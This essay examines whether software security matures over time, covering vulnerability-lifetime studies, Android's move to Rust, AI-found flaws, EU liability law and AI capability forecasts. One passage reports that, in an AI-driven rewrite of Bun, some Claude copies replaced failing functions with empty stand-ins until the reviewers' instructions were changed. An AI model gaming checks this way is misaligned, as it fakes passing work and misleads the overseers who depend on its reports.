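The finding also held over a longer period in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, in which Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They concluded that both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Repairing flaws can evidently make a program more secure even if new code is no better.

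Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code*, instead measured how long each flaw had been in the code when somebody fixed it. This measure depends less on how many people are searching for flaws. Their sample was 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 large free programs, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium, the code on which Chrome is built.

It is much harder to find out when programmers introduced a flaw than when they fixed it. Software projects record every change, so for each fix Alexopoulos and colleagues looked up when programmers had last altered the surrounding lines. They then averaged those dates, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more of the lines. On 1,171 flaws with a known origin, the method overestimated lifetimes by an average of 117 days. The errors for single flaws had a standard deviation of over 900 days, so the researchers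 drew conclusions only from groups of 20 or more.

The average flaw survived 1,501 days, or about four years. The average was two years in Chromium and almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The lifetimes roughly follow the same curve as radioactive decay, with a half-life of 1,041 days (1,501 × ln 2), or a little under three years.

The average lifetime of flaws also rose by 43 days for each later year in which they were fixed. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that programmers are still introducing flaws about as fast as before, while the code as a whole gets older, than that they are introducing fewer. A drop in new flaws would also raise the average, because the flaws left to fix would be increasingly old. But it should also have changed the shape of the curve, with fewer young flaws in it, and the curve only stretched.

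Alexopoulos and colleagues did find one hopeful sign. The code that contained flaws was on average younger than the rest, and in some projects, such as Chromium, the gap was widening. This suggests that parts of the old code had matured, in the sense that people no longer found flaws in them. Another possible explanation is that nobody was looking for flaws in that code. The researchers doubted this, since they saw no reason for flaw hunters to treat old and very old code differently, but they recommended repeating the measurement some years later.

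They also looked for an effect of fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of random or malformed inputs until something breaks. Free software developers had widely adopted it from about 2016. Linux lifetimes showed neither the burst of very old finds nor the later shortening that one would expect, even though one fuzzing tool alone had led to more than 3,000 fixes. Most of those bugs never received a CVE number, and people kept inventing new ways to test parts of Linux that had already been fuzzed heavily.

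### What happened when Android changed languages

The studies so far cover programs written mostly in C and C++, which allow the mistake that Anderson described. Google's record for Android shows what happens when a project stops writing most of its new code in those languages.

Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Kotlin, for new work. These languages rule out buffer overflows and several related errors unless a programmer deliberately switches off some of the checks. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019. Google (2024) had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. Over the same period, the memory-safety share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%. Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* (November 2025) that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time, compared with an industry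 norm of about 70%.

A falling share of memory-safety flaws can mislead, because the share would also fall if other kinds of flaw became more common. Dividing the number of memory-safety flaws by their share gives a rough total of 290 vulnerabilities in 2019 and 150 in 2024. Other kinds of flaw therefore seem to have increased from about 70 to about 115, while the total roughly halved. Google argues that overall risk fell along with the number of memory-safety flaws, because attackers find these more useful than other kinds and can more often reach them remotely.

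The drop came even though Google did not rewrite the old code, and most of Android in 2024 was still in unsafe languages. Google explains the drop by the decay curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues had measured. If flaws disappear exponentially with an average lifetime of *L* years, code that is *t* years old has e^(*t*/*L*) times fewer flaws per line than new code. Five-year-old code then has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line with the 4.1-year average of the 11 programs (e^(5/4.1)), and 7.4 times fewer with the 2.5-year average that Google uses for its own projects (e^(5/2.5)). Most flaws are therefore in recent code, so a project that makes its new code safe removes the main source of flaws, while repairs slowly improve the old code.

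Google tested the idea in a simulation in which the code base doubled every six years and took ten years to move to safe languages. Memory-safety flaws fell sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing. The actual number of flaws fell somewhat faster than in the simulation.

Android's Rust code has had far fewer known memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. By 2022 Android contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust, and Google (2022) knew of no memory-safety vulnerability in them. By late 2025 there were about 5 million lines and one such flaw, a buffer overflow that Google caught before release. Vander Stoep puts this at 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically for Android's C and C++ code.

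The ratio of 5,000 is rough, and Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x". It is based on a single flaw in the Rust code, and people have had many more years to find the flaws in the C code. Google is also judging its own policy. But even if searchers had missed 99 out of 100 memory-safety flaws in the Rust code, the density would be 20 per million lines, still 50 times lower than in the C code.

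Android, which runs on billions of phones, cut one class of flaw by more than four-fifths in five years. Programmers had struggled with that class since at least 1972, so the drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing improves. However, Android's new figures don't cover programs whose developers kept using the old languages, and those make up much of the software that everyone depends on. The severe flaw of November 2026 was in a C++ file that Google had not replaced.

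### Old flaws that AI found in 2026

Google's reasoning and the OpenBSD study both imply that code becomes safer just by staying in use while people repair it. Findings from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, are a hard test of that idea. The model was so good at finding vulnerabilities that Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners. Anthropic reported that within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

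Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest that Anthropic described in its technical report had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Another had lasted 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. In the 2022 study of 11 programs, FFmpeg's flaws had lasted three years on average. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI unit, has said that his company's models are also finding flaws that people had missed for years or decades, according to International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026).

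The OpenBSD flaw dates from about 1999, near the start of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Nobody found it during their study or in the 20 years that followed. This counts against the belief that old code becomes safe, but it does not contradict their results. They estimated that about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered in 2005, so we should expect a few very old flaws to remain.

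Anthropic's finds are a bigger problem for the decay curve. With an average lifetime of 1,501 days, about 9% of flaws should last more than ten years and fewer than 1% more than twenty. Anthropic wrote that "many" of its finds were that old but gave no percentage, and it had an obvious reason to mention the most impressive ones. But the curve covers only flaws found by 2022 with the tools available then. If a complete list contains a much larger share of old flaws, old code is still safer than new code, but by less than Google's factors of 3.4 to 7.4.

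Old code was secure partly because its flaws took so much work to find. A flaw that would take an expert months to find is a small danger until a machine can find it in hours. A program's security record can therefore worsen suddenly even if nobody changes the code. The history of boilers has no real counterpart, since a better inspector did not make a weak plate more likely to burst.

Searching helps defenders too, provided that the number of flaws is limited. Rescorla worried that fixing a flaw achieves little if nobody else would have found it. The developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in securely to distant computers, now report several cases in which AI tools found a security bug and a different researcher then found it independently, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Overlaps like these can help estimate the total number of flaws. If two people search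 the same program independently and each finds 50 flaws, 25 of them the same, the program probably contains about 100 (50 × 50 / 25). If they had only one flaw in common, the estimate would be 2,500. The OpenSSH team did not publish enough detail for this calculation, and two AI tools may well overlap because they are good at spotting the same things. Still, the overlap is a reason to doubt that the supply of flaws is unlimited.

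The number of flaws found by AI is also uncertain. Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but by 9 November VulnCheck could credit only 442 CVE entries to the company, about 0.5% of the year's total. Some of the flaws had not yet been fixed, and partners may have published others under their own names or fixed them without requesting a CVE number.

### Flaws per line, harm per user and total harm

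The trend in flaws per line differs between projects. Memory-safety flaws have become far rarer in new Android code, and repairs have improved old code in OpenBSD and Firefox. In the 11 free programs there is no sign that programmers have been introducing fewer flaws. No trustworthy series covers software as a whole, because nobody knows how much code is in use or what share of its flaws people have found. Even single projects are hard to compare. Google's historical figure for Android, 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, is about 150 times the average that Ozment and Schechter calculated for flaws of every kind in OpenBSD. Android's old code was probably not 150 times worse, since the two teams counted different things and Google had far more people and machines looking for flaws.

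Most software flaws never hurt anybody, so counts of exploited flaws measure harm better than counts of published ones. Google's security researchers saw attackers use only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports a higher, stable share of about 1.4% from VulnCheck. The table gives three series of counts of exploited flaws, one from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and two from Google.

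| What is counted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that CISA confirmed attackers had used | 245 | 283 (by autumn) |
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.5 | 18 (January to August) |
| Flaws exploited before a fix existed, per month (Google) | 8 | 11 (January to August) |

The number of exploited flaws has now risen, though in July The Star reported that it had not. If the CISA figure covers about ten months, it amounts to roughly 340 a year, an increase of almost 40%. Google's general series is up by about 70%. Flaws that attackers used before a fix existed rose from 8 to 11 a month, an increase of more than a third, though ITPro describes it as marginal. All of these increases are smaller than the doubling in published flaws. They also follow a year without clear worsening. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day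 exploits* (2026) puts the 2025 total for flaws exploited before a fix existed at 90, below the record of 100.

The number of people online hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so the number of exploited flaws per user must have risen. It is unclear whether the average user came to more harm, because a flaw may have one victim or a million, and much depends on who installs the fix. Google thinks most of the growth came from attackers using flaws soon after disclosure, and VulnCheck found that the median delay between publication and first use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. People who update quickly may be about as safe as before. But 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes, and their owners are more exposed than before.

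Total harm has probably grown, though the evidence mixes several kinds of crime. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, about four times the 2020 figure. Much of that was fraud, such as fake investments, which requires no software flaw. Total harm can also rise while each hour of use becomes safer, as happened with steamboats. Checking whether this has happened with software would require figures for victims and hours of use, which lists of exploited flaws don't include.

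## Why software flaws persist

Languages that prevent buffer overflows existed for almost half a century before Google began to favour them for Android, and many programmers still don't use them.

There are four common explanations for why software flaws persist. Engineers may not yet know how to build sound software. They may know how, but the people who decide what to build may not want to pay for it. Attackers may find a way around each improvement. Or old code may cost too much to replace, while developers keep adding new code. Several of these can be true at once, but they imply different timelines for software to mature. Nobody can predict when researchers will learn something they don't yet know, but a change in the law can alter who pays within a few years.

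### Do engineers know how to build sound software?

Gibbs and Kletnieks both thought software developers were still learning a young trade. That is not the whole problem, because people who must avoid failure do not make the same mistakes as everybody else.

In a draft of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Charles Perrow (2008), a Yale sociologist who studied industrial accidents, thought avionics was the only field making a concerted effort to use reliable and secure software. Avionics are the electronics that help fly an aircraft. Regulators expect aircraft makers to follow a standard called DO-178C, which sets stricter rules for programs whose failure could do more harm. For software that could bring down an airliner, engineers must link the code to written requirements and test every decision it makes. Suppose a program opens a valve when A and B are both true, or when C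 is true. A casual tester might try one case in which the valve opens and one in which it stays shut. Under the standard, engineers must show that A, B and C can each change the outcome alone, which takes at least four cases. A large flight-control program contains thousands of such decisions.

Mathematical proof can rule out flaws that testing misses. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may access. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires, which rules out buffer overflows in that code. Earlier testing and use had revealed 16 defects, and work on the proof revealed another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools that other projects could reuse.

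CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into processor instructions. Its creator, the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, proved that its core never changes what a program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues fed random programs to a range of compilers and reported more than 325 new bugs. They found some in the parts of CompCert that Leroy had not proved correct, but they found no wrong translation in the proved core after six years of processor time.

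The knowledge needed to prove software correct exists, but applying it takes a great deal of labour. At seL4's rate, proving a program with 35 million lines, about the size of Windows 2000, would take about 80,000 person-years, or 44,000 without the work of building the tools. The actual figure would probably be higher, because the parts of a large program interact.

Few software makers attempt anything close to this. Perrow describes the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories check products at seven levels of rigour. Of more than 400 certified products other than smartcards, only seven had reached the fifth level or higher. Smartcard makers often did reach it, and it is probably no accident that the banks that issue such cards lose money when criminals break them. (A certificate is no guarantee, however. Perrow adds that studies had not found certified programs to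 perform better than uncertified ones.)

Full proof takes two person-years per thousand lines, so one can fairly object that it is not really knowledge of how to build ordinary software. That objection is weak for buffer overflows, since Rust rules out most of them with far less effort. A better objection is that proofs and tests only compare a program with its specification, which may be wrong. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The code did what its designers had specified. Leveson blames this kind of error for nearly all software accidents, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent it.

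Ignorance explains some software accidents but few of the flaws on the CVE list. Some boiler engineers still believed in the 1860s that steam could split into explosive gases, whereas computer scientists had correctly diagnosed the buffer overflow by 1972.

### Who pays when software fails

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. He wrote that problems arise when the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers if it fails.

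His best example is the cash machine. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, but European banks are unlikely to have lacked knowledge that American banks had.

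Competition does not solve the problem if buyers cannot judge quality. Anderson uses an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so buyers learn that every car for sale is bad, and the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers are in the same position, because they can see a program's features but not its flaws.

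Sellers also have a reason to release software early. People want the word processor that everyone else uses, so an early lead tends to grow. Anderson summarised the resulting strategy as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and thought it perfectly rational for the seller. Outside checks did not solve the problem either, because under the Common Criteria the maker chose and paid the laboratory. American steamboat owners had paid their own inspectors under the law of 1838, with similar results.

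In the published version of his paper, Perrow (2011) added reasons why customers rarely demanded better software. Victims kept about 80% of security breaches quiet, so buyers could not learn which products had failed. Microsoft had won the personal computer market before most of the machines were online, when customers wanted features. Each new version of its software had to work with the old ones, which preserved their weaknesses. In his 2008 draft, Perrow noted that the US government bought about 42% of software by revenue and could have insisted on security, but the Clinton and Bush administrations preferred to leave it to the market.

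The law did not push software makers to fix flaws either. In an article from about 2002, the business magazine CFO called them "in effect exempt" from product liability, because they sold licences, with long disclaimers, rather than goods. Maryland and Virginia had recently passed a law that protected software makers even from claims over defects they knew about.

Perrow also supplies the best objection to this explanation. He wrote that financial firms bore most of the cost of online fraud themselves and tolerated it because their internet business was growing much faster than the fraud. The flaws were cheaper to live with than to fix, even for the firms that bore the losses. In 2011 he also expected that a software failure might kill 1,000 people within five or ten years, but no single failure appears to have done so. If most flaws do modest harm, leaving many of them unfixed may be sensible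 for society as well as for the seller.

Even so, incentives explain the evidence better than ignorance does. They explain the good software in aircraft and smartcards as well as the bad software elsewhere. They also fit the timing at Microsoft, which had already won its market when Bill Gates told developers in 2002 to put security first.

Incentives are also the best reason to compare software with steam. Many boilers stayed dangerous because their owners saved money that way, until inspection, insurance and liability made explosions expensive. But if software is following the same path, its slowness reflects laws and markets, and the delays they caused in making boilers safer differed by decades between Britain and the United States.

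### What European law changes

In 2024, 23 years after Anderson's paper, the European Union adopted two laws that make software companies responsible for more of the harm their products cause. Neither was fully in effect at the beginning of December 2026.

The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but its requirements take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that they must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Britain's boiler law of 1882 also allowed 24 hours for a first report.

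From 11 December 2027, the European law will require manufacturers, as well as reporting flaws, to design products with security in mind and to deal with flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. The act does not cover cars, aircraft, medical devices, non-commercial free software or programs used only through a browser. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* reports that companies that break the main rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

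The other law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). It counts software as a product, so an injured person need only prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, not that the maker was careless. A maker can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update that it could have supplied. It is no defence that a hacker did the damage. A licence agreement can't remove the right to compensation, so makers of these products can't avoid liability as that CFO described.

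However, the directive lets only people claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work. A company whose factory is shut down by ransomware cannot claim under it. Leaked personal data does not count as damage on its own, though other European laws deal with it. Since much of the loss from software flaws falls on businesses, the directive probably shifts only a minority of the total cost to software makers.

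One of its defences may also weaken over time. A maker escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. That argument was plausible for a flaw that experts had missed for 20 years, but it will be much harder to make if an AI model can find the same flaw in an afternoon.

National parliaments have been slow to put the directive into their own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that Ireland had not published a draft, though its government still promised to meet the deadline. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed a similar rule for software in October, but its final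 report is not expected before late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product* (2026). It will be years before anyone can check whether liability has reduced flaws.

### A boiler has no enemies

Anderson used a calculation to explain why attackers tend to win. In his example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, so testers find one bug per thousand hours. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one. Brian, who defends the computer, can draw on 10 million hours a year of other people's testing and finds 10,000. (Anderson wrote 100,000, which looks like a slip and overstates Brian's chances.) Although Brian has the results of 10,000 times as much testing, there is only a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug, so Paddy can almost certainly still break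 in.

The result assumes that both men find bugs at random and that Brian has to remove them one at a time. Anderson himself pointed out that the second assumption is weak. If half of the dangerous bugs are buffer overflows, a better compiler might remove them all at once. Android's move to safer languages had roughly that effect on new code.

Governments have made matters worse because they can gain from keeping software flaws secret, while nobody had a comparable reason to hide a weak boiler. Anderson imagined the head of an American spy agency whose staff discover a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, and keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

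Attackers can also target the people who use software instead of the software itself. Herb Sutter, a veteran of the committee that standardises the C++ language, argues in *Software taketh away faster than hardware giveth* (2025) that this is already happening. He writes that the price of an attack that uses an unknown flaw has risen from thousands of dollars to millions because programmers have made software harder to break into. Meanwhile, 79% of the intrusions that the security company CrowdStrike detected involved no malicious software, and phone calls that trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets rose by 442% between the first and second halves of 2024.

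Sutter wants to show that C++ is less dangerous than its critics think, so these figures suit his case. They may also have other causes. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) notes that AI-generated voices make phone fraud easier, so this fraud might have grown even if software had stayed as weak as before. Attackers who use no malicious software may also still get in through a flaw. But the rising price of attacks is good evidence that some software has become harder to break. If the standard is that attacks should be rare, expensive and seldom ruinous, software has made progress in making them expensive, while losses from internet crime have grown.

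This explanation weakens the parallel with steam, because boilers had no attackers searching for their weak points. Anderson thought piracy was a better comparison. European states used pirates as tools of policy, then gradually agreed that this was unacceptable, and needed more than a century of treaties and naval campaigns to make the oceans safe. If security depends mostly on the supply of criminals and the states that shelter them, better engineering can solve only part of the problem, and the age of the technology is a poor guide to when the problem will be solved.

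### Old code and the price of replacing it

Programs stay in use after the reasons for their design no longer apply. A company that moves a large program to a safer language must pay for the same features twice, and its customers notice nothing during the work. Factory owners kept their overhead shafts for much the same reason.

Meanwhile, developers have kept writing new code. Sutter cites an estimate that the number of software developers worldwide grew from 31 million to 47 million between 2022 and 2025, which means at least about a third of today's developers are new since 2022. Perrow had already blamed hasty training for much sloppy software when the profession was far smaller.

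Programmers can make some old code safer without rewriting it. The newest version of C++ includes a "hardened" library that checks lengths in the most common operations, so recompiling is enough to add some protection. Apple and Google already use this kind of library in hundreds of millions of lines of code, according to Sutter, and it slows programs by a fraction of one percent. Google expects it to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year. The library does not catch every memory error, and it cannot protect devices whose makers no longer issue updates.

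In 2026 the price of a full rewrite fell sharply, at least for one program. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) explains that he was tired of fixing the same kinds of crash one by one, often because the program kept using memory after giving it back. "Historically, rewrites are a terrible idea," he writes. He thought rewriting Bun by hand would take three engineers a year, during which they could fix nothing else, so he would never have done it that way.

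Instead he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do it in 11 days in May. He first tried three files, then used about 64 copies of Claude to translate all 1,448. One copy translated each file, and two others, which had not seen its reasoning, checked for mistakes. The finished translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and Sumner had the copies work on those too. At one point some copies began replacing failing functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop it. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the old program.

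The new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release and introduced 19 new ones that the team knew of by July, all since repaired. One of the 19 shows how a safer language can limit the harm from a mistake. The translation cut the capacity of an internal table of file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Large projects filled the table, which exposed an old mistake, copied from the Zig code, in which the program wrote one place past the end of a list. On Macs and Linux machines, the Zig version would have overwritten whatever was there, but the Rust version stopped with an error, so users got a crash instead of a possible security hole.

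Sumner works for Anthropic, so he had an interest in the result, but the new version is in real use. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, found signs that it contained the unreleased Rust version. It is less clear how far the example extends. Bun was only five years old, and its original author supervised the work. It also had a test suite that makes about a million checks and doesn't depend on the language of the program, so Claude could find out when it had broken something. A bank's payment system from the 1980s may have none of these advantages. Bun also still relies on large C and C++ libraries, and about 4% of its Rust code switches off some of the language's checks.

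I don't expect such cases to lead to the replacement of the world's old code soon, but they undermine the idea that its age sets a fixed pace of change. Old code persisted because replacing it took too much work, and for programs with good tests, that work has just fallen from years to days.

### Does AI add flaws faster than it removes them?

AI also writes a great deal of new code, and in 2025 much of it was insecure. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, and 45% of the answers contained a flaw from a standard list of serious ones. Larger and newer models did not do noticeably better. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero and colleagues had models build 392 small web services and successfully attacked about half of those that otherwise worked.

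*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, used more realistic tasks, 200 requests for new features in real projects. An AI agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was also secure for only 10.5%. The researchers had picked requests on which human programmers had also introduced vulnerabilities, so the result doesn't show that the agent was worse than people.

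Those models are now out of date, but in April 2026 the security writer Schneier still judged that programs people make by describing them to an AI were "generally filled with vulnerabilities". He gave one example and no count. He blamed insecure training examples and users who know nothing about security. He expected models to improve, partly because AI tools that find flaws can help train the ones that write code.

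If AI lets people write three times as much code, flaws per line must fall by two-thirds to keep the yearly total of new flaws level. Developers are also removing flaws much faster in some software, such as Chrome, where security fixes jumped in 2026. Nobody has totalled the flaws added and removed across all software.

The balance probably differs between kinds of software. Bun's rewrite removed more known bugs than it added, but it had an expert supervisor, exhaustive tests and 11 rounds of security review after the merge. A shop owner who asks a chatbot for a booking system has none of these. Schneier points out that such a program may be a poor target, since attackers usually can't get the code and its owner may delete it within weeks. He worries more about old software in cameras, cars and power grids, where AI can find flaws but often nobody can install a fix. Known flaws in those devices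 can accumulate quickly, with almost none repaired.

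## Whether slow maturing tells us when AI will become capable

Software flaws persist mainly because of who pays for them, who exploits them and what it costs to replace old code. None of this stops an AI system from learning to draft a contract or prove a theorem, so the slow maturing of information technology doesn't by itself show that capable AI is decades away. The history of computer chips is evidence against the long forecast if capability means what a system can do in a test, but the forecast is more plausible if capability means doing a job dependably.

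### Three events that people forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that people mix up when they forecast AI. A capability exists once some system, probably inside the company that built it, can do the task. Deployment follows when people build the capability into widely used products and routines. Transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

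The lags of earlier technologies all measure the time between a working machine and the transformation it brought. Edison's power station could light lamps in 1882, 37 years before electricity's best period. Such a lag may help predict how long an existing machine will take to spread, but it can't predict when engineers will build one that doesn't exist yet.

The wording of a question can also change a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same. The 69-year gap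 is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single survey date.

### Chips improved while software stayed insecure

Steam engines became more capable slowly. Crafts's coal figures imply that their fuel efficiency rose 15-fold in about two centuries, doubling roughly every 50 years. If every general-purpose technology improved at that pace, a long forecast for AI's capability would be reasonable.

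Chips improved about 25 times faster. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI models, had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years.

Software security had no comparable trend. James Anderson described the buffer overflow a year after Intel's chip appeared, and Google was still fixing a severe one in Android in November 2026. Anyone who had concluded from the state of software security in 1985 that computers would improve slowly would have been wrong by a factor of about a thousand within 20 years.

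Capability and maturity can advance at different rates because they depend on different things. Engineers make a chip more powerful by improving its ordinary operation, whereas an attacker needs only one flaw, so a computer can become far more useful without becoming harder to break into. The 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov did not depend on whether a hacker could have broken into the machine.

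This counterexample shows that poor security does not imply slow progress, but AI could still progress slowly for some other reason. Transistors are also an input, and having a thousand times as many did not make word processors a thousand times better. AI's capability depends more directly on hardware. Models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computing power, and Sarma and colleagues consider these regularities, called scaling laws, some of the more trustworthy evidence for a forecast.

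### When a system is capable of a job

A defender of the long forecast can reply that none of this is real capability, because reliability is part of competence. Nobody would call a driver competent if they crashed once a week, however well they drove in between. On this view, a system that fails unpredictably can't do the job at all.

Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job only 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). To finish 99 jobs out of 100, it has to get each step right about 99.99% of the time. A system can therefore do well on short tasks and still fail at most long ones.

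Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives examples from Narayanan and Kapoor, who call this the capability-reliability gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which tests memorised knowledge much more than the skills lawyers use with clients. A hospital tool that predicted sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in general, the tasks that are easiest to score are the least like professional work.

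They also describe how slow deployment could hold back capability itself. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, needed about three hours to become better at chess than any human. In 2025, after some 20 years of development, Waymo's self-driving cars still did not take passengers on freeways or in snow, because engineers could find many of the cars' mistakes only by driving on real roads. If most work is like driving, each improvement has to wait until people have used the previous version.

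This argument is serious for driving and medicine but much weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. Chatbot makers also don't have to wait long for people to try their products, since close to half of American workers already use generative AI.

Security flaws give the argument little support, because security and reliability are different. But they overlap in some jobs. An AI agent that reads a company's email and pays its bills has to resist messages written to trick it, so security is part of doing that job well.

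METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress in a way that takes reliability into account. It times human experts on software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a chosen level. This length is the model's time horizon. At a success rate of 50%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours in December 2025. At 80%, the longest horizon of any model in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), or about a third as long.

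Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the 80% horizon grows as quickly, it will reach the current 50% horizon, which is three times as long, in only seven to ten months. The 80% horizon doubled almost at once, to 3 hours and 6 minutes, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May.

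METR's figures cover only software tasks, and many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. A taxi driver who completed only four trips in five, for example, would lose the job. The figures don't show how much longer it will take to reach 99.9%, so that part of the case for a long forecast remains unanswered.

### What two tests measured

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on whole jobs in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animations, architectural designs and small games, and gave the agents the same instructions and files. The freelancers had spent an average of about 29 hours on each project. People then judged whether each agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's.

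In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects. The next best models in its table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%. The agents had to do the whole job, and a half-finished animation or a file that won't open counted as a failure, so the rise is hard to dismiss as skill at exam questions.

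The index still leaves out negotiating with a client, working in a team and finding out halfway through that the client wanted something else, because its projects come with complete instructions. The average also doesn't show how reliable a model is on a given project. A model might do the same two-fifths of the projects well every time, in which case customers can learn which ones to give it. Or it might succeed on any project about two times in five, and then somebody has to check everything.

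The other test, ARC-AGI-3, examines whether a system can cope with something unfamiliar and isn't tied to any occupation. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that an AI agent has to explore a small interactive world with no stated rules or goal, work out what it is supposed to do, and do it. At launch, humans could solve all of these worlds, while the leading models scored under 1%.

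Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to a model and its moves back.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
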